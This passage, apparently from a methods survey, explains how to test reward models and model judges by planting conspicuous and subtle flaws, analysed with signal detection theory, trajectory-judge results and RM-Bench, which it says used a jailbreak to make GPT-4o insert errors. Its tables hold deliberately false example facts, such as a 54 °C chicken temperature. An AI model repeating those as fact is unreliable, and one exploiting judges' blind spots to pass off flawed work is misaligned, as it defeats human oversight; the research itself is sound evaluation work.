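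3. Confirm that the flaw is real and that nothing else changed. Comparing the two texts word by word settles whether anything else changed, but whether the edit is an error takes judgement. Yang and colleagues use a model to check that the defect is present and makes the answer worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), which alters descriptions of programming tasks, uses a different model for checking than for writing the changes, and people then review a sample. The checking model also rates whether a developer might plausibly have written the altered description.

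4. Have separate people rate severity and conspicuousness. The severity raters see the two versions side by side, with the error marked and explained. The other group sees one version each, with some clean parents mixed in, and has a fixed time to mark anything wrong. The share of readers who mark the planted flaw is its noticing rate. The groups must be separate because someone who knows about an error can no longer show how easy it is to miss.

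5. Match the mutants. Each conspicuous mutant needs a subtle partner from the same parent, with similar severity and length, in a similar position, and with the same number of changed words.

6. Add harmless edits as controls. Almost any edit moves a reward model's score slightly, and a model that responded to edits at random would kill about half of all mutants. Swapping one word for a synonym shows how much the score moves when nothing is wrong.

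*Reward Auditor* (2025) tests reward models with edits that should leave their preferences unchanged, including typing errors in the user's prompt and more detailed, better-structured versions of an answer. Typing errors in the answer itself would be flaws, and extra detail may improve it, so neither makes a good control here. The amount of editing also matters. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from documents, found that the same editing operator could make a subtle stylistic change or destroy the evidence, depending on how much noise it added. It therefore uses a model judge to check whether each edit preserves the meaning, and two of the researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100 pairs.

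### A catalogue of operators

The following operators run roughly from conspicuous to subtle. All the examples come from an imagined answer about the heart.

| Operator | Correct text | Flawed text |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble letters | The heart has four chambers. | Teh hrate hsa fuor cmahbesr. |
| Go off topic | The heart has four chambers. | Paris is the capital of France. |
| Cut the text short | Blood leaves the left ventricle through the aorta. | Blood leaves the left ventricle through the |
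| Break the formatting | A table of the four chambers | The same words on one line, with stray bars between them |
| Repeat a sentence | The heart is a muscle. | The heart is a muscle. The heart is a muscle. |
| Misspell a word | the aorta | the aorrta |
| Contradict an earlier line | …so all four chambers fill with blood. | …so all three chambers fill with blood. |
| Reverse an instruction | Do not stop taking beta blockers suddenly. | You can stop taking beta blockers suddenly. |
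| Overstate a claim | Chest pain is sometimes a sign of a heart attack. | Chest pain is always a sign of a heart attack. |
| Swap a related term | The pulmonary vein carries oxygen-rich blood. | The pulmonary artery carries oxygen-rich blood. |
| Change a number | A normal resting pulse is 60 to 100 beats a minute. | A normal resting pulse is 70 to 110 beats a minute. |
| Break a step but keep the result | 70 beats of 70 ml make about 5 litres a minute. | 70 beats of 80 ml make about 5 litres a minute. |
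| Invent a source | Harvey, *De Motu Cordis* (1628) | Harvey, *De Cursu Sanguinis* (1628) |

The order is a guess, based partly on Shafto's finding that proofreaders catch misspellings more often than errors of meaning. A nurse, though, would probably spot the wrong pulse range before the misspelled "aorta". The noticing rates from step 4 should replace this order. Severity also varies within an operator, since changing a number can cause a trivial error in a date or a fatal one in a dose.

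A short script can scramble, repeat or misspell text. The operators further down usually need a person or a language model to find a replacement that is wrong but plausible, which creates other problems.

### Rating severity

Wang's nine-level scale, from the ERRORQUAKE benchmark, is a useful starting point.

| Score | Level | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Correct | Accurate and complete |
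| 0.5 | Trivial imprecision | A date off by one where it makes no difference |
| 1.0 | Minor imprecision | A wrong middle name |
| 1.5 | Moderate imprecision | A detail that could lead to a modestly wrong conclusion |
| 2.0 | Moderate error | The wrong year for a major event |
| 2.5 | Substantial error | One wrong claim central to the question, or several others |
| 3.0 | Major error | An answer built around the wrong law |
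| 3.5 | Minor fabrication | Confidently invented information in one place |
| 4.0 | Major fabrication | An invented statute, book or court case |

The scale needs some changes before it can be used to compare factual errors with other flaws. It doesn't cover garbled text. Its top two levels are defined by the kind of error rather than the harm done, so an invented book title in an aside could outrank a wrong dosage. Level 0.5 is defined as an error that wouldn't mislead a careful reader, so it depends partly on how easily people see that the error is false. For matched pairs, it would be better to keep the nine steps but define each by what happens to a reader who relies on the answer. Garbling a dosage and deleting it would then get the same score, because both leave the reader without a dose.

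People should rate the answers, or at least check the ratings. In an audit of 340 answers that model judges had scored 2.0, an expert thought 33.5% deserved only 0 or 0.5. The judges had often marked down correct answers for cautious wording or for rounding a number differently. For Wang's human raters, the figure was 13.7%. But in a pilot study, the human rater reliably distinguished only six of the scale's nine levels. Averaging several raters' scores and matching mutants to within half a point is probably about as precise as the method allows.

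Noticing rates are also noisy. If 5 of 20 readers spot an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Unless a study can recruit many readers for each mutant, it should rely more on averages across an operator's mutants than on the rate for any single mutant.

### One parent, four mutants

Suppose a user asks how to cook chicken safely, and the parent answer includes this sentence: "Since 2006, the US Department of Agriculture has advised cooking chicken until the thickest part reaches 74 °C." The table shows four mutants and a control, with invented ratings and scores.

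| Version | Edit | Severity | Readers who notice | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled temperature | "74" becomes "#?" | 3.0 | 95% | 2.1 |
| Wrong temperature | "74" becomes "54" | 3.0 | 25% | 0.3 |
| Misspelling | "chicken" becomes "chikcen" | 0.5 | 80% | 0.9 |
| Wrong year | "2006" becomes "2005" | 0.5 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Harmless edit | "advised" becomes "recommended" | 0.0 | n/a | 0.2 |

The two temperature mutants are equally severe, and each changes one item in the same place. Write $y_0$ for the parent, $y_A$ for the garbled version and $y_B$ for the version with the wrong temperature. The difference between their reward gaps is

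$$\big[r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_A)\big]-\big[r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_B)\big]=r(x,y_B)-r(x,y_A)$$

The parent's score cancels out when the two flawed answers are compared. Here the answer with the wrong temperature scores 1.8 points higher than the other. The parent is still needed to tell whether the reward model penalises the wrong temperature at all. In this example the penalty is only 0.3 points, slightly more than the gap of 0.2 for a harmless synonym.

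The misspelling lowers the score three times as much as the wrong temperature does, although it does almost no harm. But one parent answer proves little, because the model may happen to score the word "chikcen" unusually low. A real study would repeat the comparison over hundreds of parent answers and vary where the edits fall, since here the year comes first in the sentence and the temperature last.

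### Kill rates in a study of class diagrams

Delcourt and colleagues applied mutation testing to model judges of domain class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a piece of software and how they relate. The judges compare a diagram with a written description of the software and list what is wrong with the diagram. Starting from 50 pairs of diagrams and descriptions, the team used 11 operators to make 547 mutants. The six judges, made from three language models with two prompts each, together killed 82.4% of the mutants.

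| Planted defect | Kill rate |
|---|---|
| Attribute from an unrelated domain | 97.8% |
| Class from an unrelated domain | 95.8% |
| Technical attribute that doesn't belong in the diagram | 92.6% |
| Technical class that doesn't belong in the diagram | 86.6% |
| Irrelevant association | 77.5% |
| Plausible but unjustified attribute | 77.2% |
| Plausible but unjustified class | 76.5% |
| Reversed relationship | 76.3% |
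| Missing relationship | 72.8% |
| Missing class | 72.6% |
| Missing attribute | 62.3% |

The judges caught nearly every addition that was obviously out of place, as a jet engine would be in a diagram of a library. They missed about a quarter of the plausible additions and more than a third of the removed attributes. This resembles the pattern people worry about in reward models. But nobody matched the defects on severity, and a script chose at random which elements to remove, so some removals may have done little harm. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants from pilot runs and found that 10 were hardly worse than the original diagrams.

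The way they counted kills also favours judges that complain a lot. A program compared a description of the planted defect, such as "the class Library is missing", with each complaint in the judge's list, and counted the mutant as killed if any complaint was similar enough in meaning. Every extra complaint is another chance of a match. On unaltered diagrams, the judges averaged about seven complaints. If each irrelevant complaint had a 5% chance of matching by accident, seven of them would produce a kill 30% of the time ($1 - 0.95^7$), even if the judge had missed the defect.

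Similar kill rates can be misleading. GPT-5-mini killed 86.6% of mutants and GPT-5.3-codex killed 87.1%, but when experts checked the models' complaints about unaltered diagrams, they found 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's valid and 63.7% of GPT-5.3-codex's. This resembles the problem that Papadakis and colleagues found with large test suites. A scalar reward model can't list complaints, but it can get undeserved kills by scoring any edited text lower, which is another reason to include harmless edits.

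### How the pairs go wrong

Planting a factual error can also damage the writing. Replacing "artery" with "vein" in the phrase "an artery" leaves "an vein", and a reward model may lower the score because of the grammar. Readers who don't know the subject can check for this by saying which version sounds more natural. This is better than discarding every flawed answer to which a language model assigns a lower probability than the original. A model that has learned the fact will also assign the false version a lower probability, so that filter would remove many of the errors that the reward model can detect.

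A language model that writes the mutants may also leave recognisable traces, such as an overused phrase or a tendency to round numbers up. The reward model could then respond to the traces instead of the error. Having the same language model write the harmless edits helps, because the traces then appear in both the edits and the mutants. Using each word equally often as the right and the wrong answer also helps. If "pulmonary artery" is correct in half the parents and false in half the mutants, the reward model can't do well just by giving the phrase a low score.

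Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted mistakes in scientific papers using a five-stage process with automatic checks. Of 40 examined by hand, 33 were judged valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous, and the doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and altered empirical claims. Subtle changes are therefore more likely to be harmless than garbling, which biases the test towards finding that reward models punish conspicuous flaws more. Suppose 17.5% of the subtly altered answers (7 in 40) contain no real error, and a perfect grader scores half of these below the originals by chance. It would score 91% of the subtly altered answers and 100% of the garbled ones below their originals, so the test would show a 9-point difference that the grader did not cause.

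Strict checking can introduce the opposite bias. If the checkers discard every error they can't recognise, they remove the most subtle ones and make the reward model look better than it is. The checkers should see the parent answer, the exact edit and a source that settles the fact, so that they only have to confirm the error, not find it.

Finally, more severe flaws may also be more conspicuous. Telling people to cook chicken to 14 °C is more dangerous than telling them 54 °C, but it is also easier to spot. Chopra and colleagues found that severity and conspicuousness were largely independent in their translation errors, but this may not hold for other operators. A regression can try to separate their effects on the reward gap, but the variance of its estimates is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so they become less precise as the correlation $\rho$ grows. At a correlation of 0.9, a study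 needs about five times as many mutants for the same precision as it would if the two were uncorrelated. It takes less work to deliberately write more mutants of the rarer kinds, those with harmless but glaring flaws and those with dangerous but plausible ones.

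## Measuring detection separately from strictness

A grader can raise its kill rate by getting better at telling flawed answers from correct ones, or just by becoming stricter with both. For example, a grader that flags every answer catches every planted error, but its verdicts are useless. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals, measures detection and strictness separately.

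### Two distributions and a cut-off

The theory assumes that each answer gives the grader some evidence of a flaw, and that the amount varies because some correct answers look odd and some flawed ones look fine. Suppose the evidence is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for correct answers and 2 for flawed ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The distributions overlap, so no cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. A grader that flags everything above 0.5 will flag 93.3% of the flawed answers, which is its hit rate $H$, and 30.9% of the correct ones, which is its false-alarm rate $F$.

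These numbers come from a worked example by Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In practice researchers see only the two rates and have to work backwards to the curves. They use the function $z(p)$, which gives the point on a standard normal curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.933) = 1.5$ and $z(0.309) = -0.5$. Sensitivity and the criterion are then

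$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $d'$, the distance between the two means in standard deviations, is 2. The criterion $c$ is −0.5 because the cut-off is half a standard deviation below the midpoint between the means. A negative $c$ means the grader is strict and flags readily, while a positive $c$ means it is lenient.

If the grader moves its cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5, the hit rate falls to 69.1% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%. Sensitivity is still 2, but $c$ is now +0.5. With equal numbers of correct and flawed answers, the grader is right 81% of the time at either cut-off, so accuracy would not show the change.

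*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two models with similar accuracy but opposite tendencies. On a test of whether models use a software tool when they should, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

Detection and strictness need to be measured separately because problems with them have different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items towards the end of a shift. This is usually because they become less willing to flag things, so remedies for failing perception would not help.

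### Why strictness affects the comparison between flaws

If a grader uses the same cut-off for conspicuous and subtle flaws, strictness alone cannot make it more sensitive to one kind than the other, but it can affect how large the difference looks. The next table gives hit rates at three cut-offs for a grader with a $d'$ of 3 for garbled text and 1 for wrong dosages.

| False-alarm rate | Garbled text flagged | Wrong dosages flagged | Difference |
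|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 9% | 66 points |
| 10% | 96% | 39% | 57 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 84% | 16 points |

The strictest grader is no better than before at telling subtle errors from correct answers. Its hit rate alone might suggest that the problem is nearly solved, but the grader also flags half of all correct answers.

The criterion $c$ can also mislead, because its zero point is the midpoint between the correct and flawed distributions, which moves when the flaws change. Rearranging the formulas gives $c = -z(F) - d'/2$. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the grader in the table has a $c$ of −0.22 for garbled text and +0.78 for wrong dosages, so it seems strict about the first and lenient about the second, although its cut-off is the same for both. Dong and colleagues similarly point out that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples, so it can't be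 compared across benchmarks. The false-alarm rate on the shared clean parents is a safer way to compare strictness across mutation operators.

The noticing rates used to measure conspicuousness also depend on strictness, because readers differ in how sure they need to be before they mark something. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 27.7% of the people shown an unexpected stimulus said they had not noticed it, but 58.5% of these then answered a question about it correctly, where guessing would give 50%. So some people who report noticing nothing have still taken in a little information about it. Comparing how often readers mark the planted flaw with how often they mark the same place in the clean parent would at least correct for the marks they make out of general suspicion.

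### ROC curves and forced choices

Moving the cut-off from one end of the scale to the other and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each point gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a grader that cannot tell flawed from correct answers and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. If both distributions are normal and have the same spread, the area is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$, the inverse of $z$, turns a distance back into a proportion. A $d'$ of 2 gives an area of 0.92.

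Some graders see two answers side by side and have to pick the better one. They don't need a cut-off, since they can pick whichever answer looks less suspicious. The proportion of correct choices $p$ then equals the area under the ROC curve, which gives

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(p)$$

A grader that is right in 76% of comparisons has a $d'$ of 1. The formula for $d'$ includes a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ because a comparison uses evidence from two answers, which makes it easier than judging one answer alone.

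The formula assumes normal distributions with equal spread, independent evidence from the two answers, and no preference for the first or second position. Model judges often violate the last assumption. Suppose a judge with a true $d'$ of 1 favors the first answer, so it is right 96% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 38% when it comes second. Its average accuracy is 67%, from which the formula gives a $d'$ of only 0.62. Showing every pair in both orders makes it possible to correct for this bias. If $H$ is the share of first-place choices when the first answer is correct and $F$ is the share when the second is, then $[z(H) - z(F)]/\sqrt{2}$ recovers the true $d'$ of 1.

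### A reward as the evidence

A reward model outputs the evidence for a judgment as a score, whereas in a person that evidence is hidden. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a checklist. A developer who discards every answer with a reward below 2 applies the same kind of rule, except that a low score indicates a flaw. Because the scores are visible, a researcher can try every cut-off and draw the ROC curve directly, without assuming normal distributions.

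A single cut-off for all prompts can make a reward model look much worse than it is, because training on comparisons leaves the average score for each prompt arbitrary, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies. Suppose a flaw lowers the score by 1 point on average, scores for the same prompt vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the averages for different prompts vary with a standard deviation of 3. The total standard deviation is about 3.04, so a single cut-off gives a $d'$ of only 0.33. Comparing each mutant with its own clean parent removes the variation between prompts. The reward gap then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, the kill rate is 92%, and the forced-choice formula gives a $d'$ of 2.

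Both values are correct, but they have different uses. The first applies when a developer filters a mixed dataset with one threshold. The second is more relevant to best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the selected answer nor the best policy.

Raw reward gaps can't be compared across models because each model has its own scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every gap ten times larger without changing any rankings. The units in signal detection theory are also arbitrary. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* points out that setting the standard deviation to 1 is a convention.

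An invented example shows how badly raw gaps can mislead.

| | Average gap for wrong dosages | Standard deviation of the gaps | Kill rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 69% | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 98% | 2.8 |

Model A deducts three times as much on average but is far worse at ranking the wrong dosage below the right one.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the gaps makes these models comparable, but it can also lower a model's score for taking severity into account. If a model deducts 1 point for mildly wrong dosages and 9 for lethal ones, its gaps vary a lot for a good reason, but the larger spread reduces its score. When the size of the penalty matters, the spread of the gaps for harmless edits is a better unit. It is the same for every type of edit, so dividing by it preserves the ratio between the penalties for a typo and a wrong dosage. Within a single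 model, that ratio can be calculated from the raw gaps.

Harmless edits can also be used to measure the false-alarm rate. Suppose that swapping in a synonym lowers the score 60% of the time, because the reward model tends to score any edited text slightly lower, and that swapping in a wrong temperature lowers it 70% of the time. With the reward gap as the evidence and zero as the cut-off, $d'$ is $z(0.70) - z(0.60) = 0.27$. The 70% kill rate alone would overstate how well the model detects errors, because most of it comes from that tendency.

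### Trajectory-judge and its clean twins

Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge*, which planted faults in the work of a simulated refund desk, shows how misleading hit rates can be for model judges. The set contains 400 runs: 100 correct ones and 50 for each of six faults. The faulty agent

- looks up the order twice and never reads the refund policy
- requests the policy for an invented product
- pays a refund without checking eligibility
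- refunds more than the authorised amount
- stops before resolving the request
- adds an invented promise to its reply

A program makes one change at a known step and then replays the run, so the label of every run is certain.

Mohammadi calls a fault loud if the customer's case ends with the wrong refund or without a required escalation, and silent if the case still ends correctly. A loud fault can therefore be inconspicuous, as when the customer is paid too much but the reply looks normal.

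One judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 84% of the loud faults, 45% of the silent ones and 33% of the clean runs. Plugging these rates into the formula gives

$$d'_{\text{loud}} = z(0.84) - z(0.33) \approx 1.43, \qquad d'_{\text{silent}} = z(0.45) - z(0.33) \approx 0.31$$

The judge seems fairly good at detecting loud faults and somewhat able to detect silent ones. But the 33% is an average over very different cases. The judge flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund and 10 of the 17 with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 in which the agent rightly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Some faults can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge flagged most clean runs of that kind, so its hit rate on those faults would be high even if it could not detect them.

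Paired discrimination removes this problem by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from. If $J$ is 1 when the judge flags a run and 0 when it doesn't, $\tau_i$ is a faulty run and $\tau_i^0$ is its clean parent, then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(\tau_i) - J(\tau_i^0)\big]$$

Detection is the flag rate on the mutants minus the flag rate on their parents. It was +0.393 for the loud faults and +0.048 for the silent ones. It was exactly zero for the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, because the judge received the same text both times.

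All of the judge's real detection therefore came from the two faults that change the reply. The judge flagged all 50 runs in which the agent stopped early and the customer was told that someone would get back to them. It flagged 25 of the 50 runs with an invented promise. It also flagged 17 of the 50 clean parent runs in each group, so strictness can't explain the difference. Sensitivity was about 2.7 for the unfinished requests and 0.4 for the invented promises. The judge thus detected the conspicuous fault better than the subtle one, which is the pattern at issue in reward models. However, nobody matched the two faults for severity, and a customer might reasonably mind the missing refund more.

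The other judges show why the flag rate on clean runs matters.

| Judge | Faults flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| 14B model, reads the reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B model, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 14B model, majority of three such checks | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| 8B model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

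The 8B model has the highest hit rate, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are right, was a high 0.85, but flagging every run would give about the same score because three quarters of the runs are faulty. Still, the model named the exact faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it seems to have had some information about the faults that its yes-or-no verdicts didn't reflect.

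The 14B model that checked every step caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. Each invented promise was one of four fixed sentences. The model flagged the one offering a voucher all 8 times, but it flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs combined. In 11 of the 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

Mohammadi later reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs it. Its hit rates on the four faults not visible in the reply fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and its flags on the 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. Paired discrimination on those faults stayed at zero. The software update had made the judge more lenient, but anyone tracking only hit rates would have thought it had become worse at detecting these faults.

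These results cover one simulated business and two fairly small models, so the percentages won't carry over to other judges, though the zero will hold for any judge that sees only the request and the reply.

### Where paired discrimination and d′ fall short

Paired discrimination is a difference between two rates, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that such differences still mix sensitivity with strictness. A judge with a $d'$ of 2 scores 0.68 when its criterion is neutral but 0.48 when it is strict enough to flag half of all correct answers. A judge that flags 76% of clean parents cannot score above +0.24. A score of zero indicates no sensitivity at any level of strictness, unless the judge flags everything or nothing, but larger scores are harder to compare between judges that differ in strictness.

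Sensitivity, by contrast, accounts for strictness well but is unreliable at extreme rates. If a grader flags none of the clean runs, $z(F)$ is minus infinity. A standard fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of runs in each group. For the 14B judge that checked every step, this gives a $d'$ of about 3.6. But with only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would put $d'$ nearer 2.9. For the 8B judge, the corrected value is −0.3, which looks worse than chance but depends on the three runs it didn't flag. Reporting both measures, along with the raw rates, lets readers see when one of them is unreliable.

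### What changes when models change their answers

Several 2026 studies have applied the theory to language models. In two of them, attaching an explanation to the work changed the grader's strictness without clearly changing its sensitivity.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the customer's requirements, and the reviews always contained the evidence. The researchers varied only the procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. When the reviews did not identify the restaurant, the most elaborate trace had the following effect compared with no trace.

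| | No trace | Most elaborate trace |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations rejected | 99% | 100% |
| Good recommendations rejected | 39% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| $d'$ | 2.42 | 2.68 |
| $c$ | −0.94 | −1.58 |

The graders became stricter, and the ten-point fall in accuracy came entirely from rejecting good recommendations. The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. The graders caught practically every error with or without a trace, so the test could not have shown an improvement and would have shown little change unless sensitivity fell sharply. When a grader misses nothing, $d'$ also depends on the correction applied to the perfect hit rate. A tenth as many trials with the same result would have given about 1.9 instead of 2.68. There were only 19 different tasks, and the two Claude Opus models barely reacted to the traces. Naming the restaurant in each review substantially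 reduced false alarms.

Explanations had the opposite effect in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 judges on whether answers to questions about images were right. When a plausible explanation came with the answer, the judges rejected about 29% of wrong answers, down from 42%. They also rejected fewer right answers, about 12% instead of 23%, so accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The criterion moved by about 0.4 towards acceptance, and average sensitivity showed no clear change. The paper treats accepting as the "yes" response, so its $c$ went down. It would go up in the convention used here, where "yes" means flagging a flaw, so the sign of $c$ needs checking before results from different papers are compared.

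It isn't clear why explanations made one set of graders harsher and the other more lenient, since the tasks, models and explanations all differed. In both cases, accuracy was a poor measure of what had changed. It fell sharply for the harsher graders, although they still caught almost every error, and hardly moved for the more lenient ones, although they accepted many more wrong answers.

Developers can also shift strictness on purpose. Dong and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that made it readier to act, and trained four models to imitate copies of themselves pushed in that direction. The criterion moved without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too cautious and fell for models that had been too ready to act. A judge's accuracy can therefore improve after this kind of adjustment even if it has not learned to recognise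 more errors.

Other changes affect both sensitivity and the criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, across 168,000 attempts at factual questions. The evidence was the probability that three small models gave to their own answers, so the study measured confidence, not grading. At higher temperatures the criterion shifted and sensitivity rose. For one model, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Higher temperatures changed which answers the model gave and spread out their probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. Asking two of the models to be more conservative barely moved the criterion but lowered sensitivity, so a prompt that asks for strictness is not a reliable way to adjust strictness alone.

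Cacioli also found that the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, but $d'$ assumes equal spread. Suppose the evidence for flawed answers has 1.67 times the standard deviation of the evidence for correct ones, a ratio within the range Cacioli found for the two distributions. The grader from the start of this section, with means of 0 and 2, would then get a $d'$ of 1.4 with its cut-off at 0.5 and 1.8 with its cut-off at 1.5, even though the evidence was the same. The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem, so it is the better measure for any grader that outputs a score.

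Training can change sensitivity itself by changing how a model uses the information it holds. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how well six open-weight models could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Simple classifiers could read the right answer from the models' internal activity, but the models' own answers made poor use of it, and the assistant training lowered their $d'$ by 0.34 on average. Some $d'$ values were below zero, meaning that the models treated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Moving the criterion cannot cause this, because it makes "AI" answers more or less frequent for both kinds of text. By contrast, telling the models that a different share of the texts came from AI mostly moved the criterion.

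The same kind of training improved answers on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. If a reward model likewise fails to use information encoded in its underlying language model, adjusting a threshold will not fix that.

### What to report

A test of whether graders penalise conspicuous flaws more should report results for each mutation operator separately, because an average over operators depends mostly on how many mutants of each kind the researchers made. For a judge that flags answers, the results should include the hit rate, the flag rate on the clean answers the mutants were made from, $d'$ and paired discrimination. For a scalar reward model, they should include the kill rate, the forced-choice $d'$, and the average reward gap divided by the spread of the gaps for harmless edits. Mohammadi also recommends separating the flaws that reach the grader's input from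 those that don't.

The uncertainty intervals should treat the parent answer as the independent unit, because a judge that rates a parent poorly will probably flag all of its mutants. With 100 parents, four mutants each and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same parent, the 400 comparisons carry about as much information as 160 independent ones ($400/[1 + 3 \times 0.5]$). An interval that ignores the correlation will be too narrow by a factor of about 1.6.

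The bootstrap deals with this by drawing parents at random with replacement, along with all their mutants and controls, and recalculating the results. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. Each repetition should also calculate the difference between a conspicuous and a subtle operator, since both use the same parents. Resampling parents is still not enough when many mutants share a wording. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used only four sentences, so resampling the parents would give little information about how the judge would handle a fifth.

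Finally, researchers should report how the grader treats harmless edits, and compare the flawed answers with these as well as with the clean parents. If a judge flags 50% of answers with a changed date, 20% of the clean parents and 45% of the parents with a harmless synonym, its paired discrimination is +0.30, but only 0.05 of that is a response to the wrong date.

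## Testing reward models that output a single score

Most public tests of scalar reward models are designed to rank the models, not to compare how they treat conspicuous and subtle flaws, but the two main benchmarks contain both kinds of flaw. Several later studies measured how much a visible feature, such as a hedge or extra length, affects the score compared with the answer's correctness.

### RM-Bench

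Older benchmarks usually paired a good answer from a strong language model with a bad answer from a weak one, so a reward model could do well just by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues largely removed this shortcut in RM-Bench by having GPT-4o write both answers in most pairs.

The researchers obtained the wrong answers differently in each subject. For general chat, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. People then checked that the original was right and that the error had been inserted, which left fewer than 200 of the 519 prompts. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and used the known solution or unit tests to pick one right and one wrong. The safety pairs contrast a refusal with an answer. Refusing is correct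 when the request is harmful and wrong when it only sounds harmful, as with a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The harmful answers, which appear in about a fifth of all pairs, are the only exception to the single-writer rule because they came from an uncensored version of Llama.

GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three correct versions and three wrong ones give nine comparisons per prompt.

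| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In a normal comparison, both answers have the same style. In a hard one, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and in an easy one, the correct answer does. The reward model in the Schrödinger's cat example narrowly passed a normal comparison and failed a hard one. Across the whole benchmark, it ranked the correct answer higher in 70% of normal comparisons and 52% of hard ones.

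Of the nearly 40 models tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy. It got 89.0% of easy comparisons right, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Its hard score is close to 50% because the wrong answer's more elaborate style roughly cancelled out the correct answer's advantage. If the reward gaps are normally distributed, correctness added about 0.67 standard deviations to the gap ($z(0.747)$), and the more elaborate style added about 0.66 (half the difference between $z(0.890)$ and $z(0.466)$).

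The benchmark's headline result, 46.6%, is one model's hard accuracy from 2024. Among the 20 models with the best averages, hard accuracy ranged from 33.1% to 69.4%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy but got only 57.5% of the easy comparisons right. It evidently gave higher scores to short, plain answers, which helps when the wrong answer is the elaborate one. Hard accuracy therefore reflects both how well a model detects errors and which style it scores higher. Normal accuracy is the better measure of error detection, and SOLAR's was an unremarkable 67.6%.

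The differences between subjects bear more directly on conspicuousness. Averaged over all nine comparisons, the Skywork model scored 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. Each of the top 20 models scored higher on safety than on any other subject. A refusal is recognisable from its first few words, while an error in a program may be a single wrong symbol. The scores therefore fit the idea that reward models handle obvious flaws better, but there are other explanations. The training data may contain more examples of refusals, and the uncensored model's style may have made its answers easy to identify.

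Giving correctness its own score did not solve the problem. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

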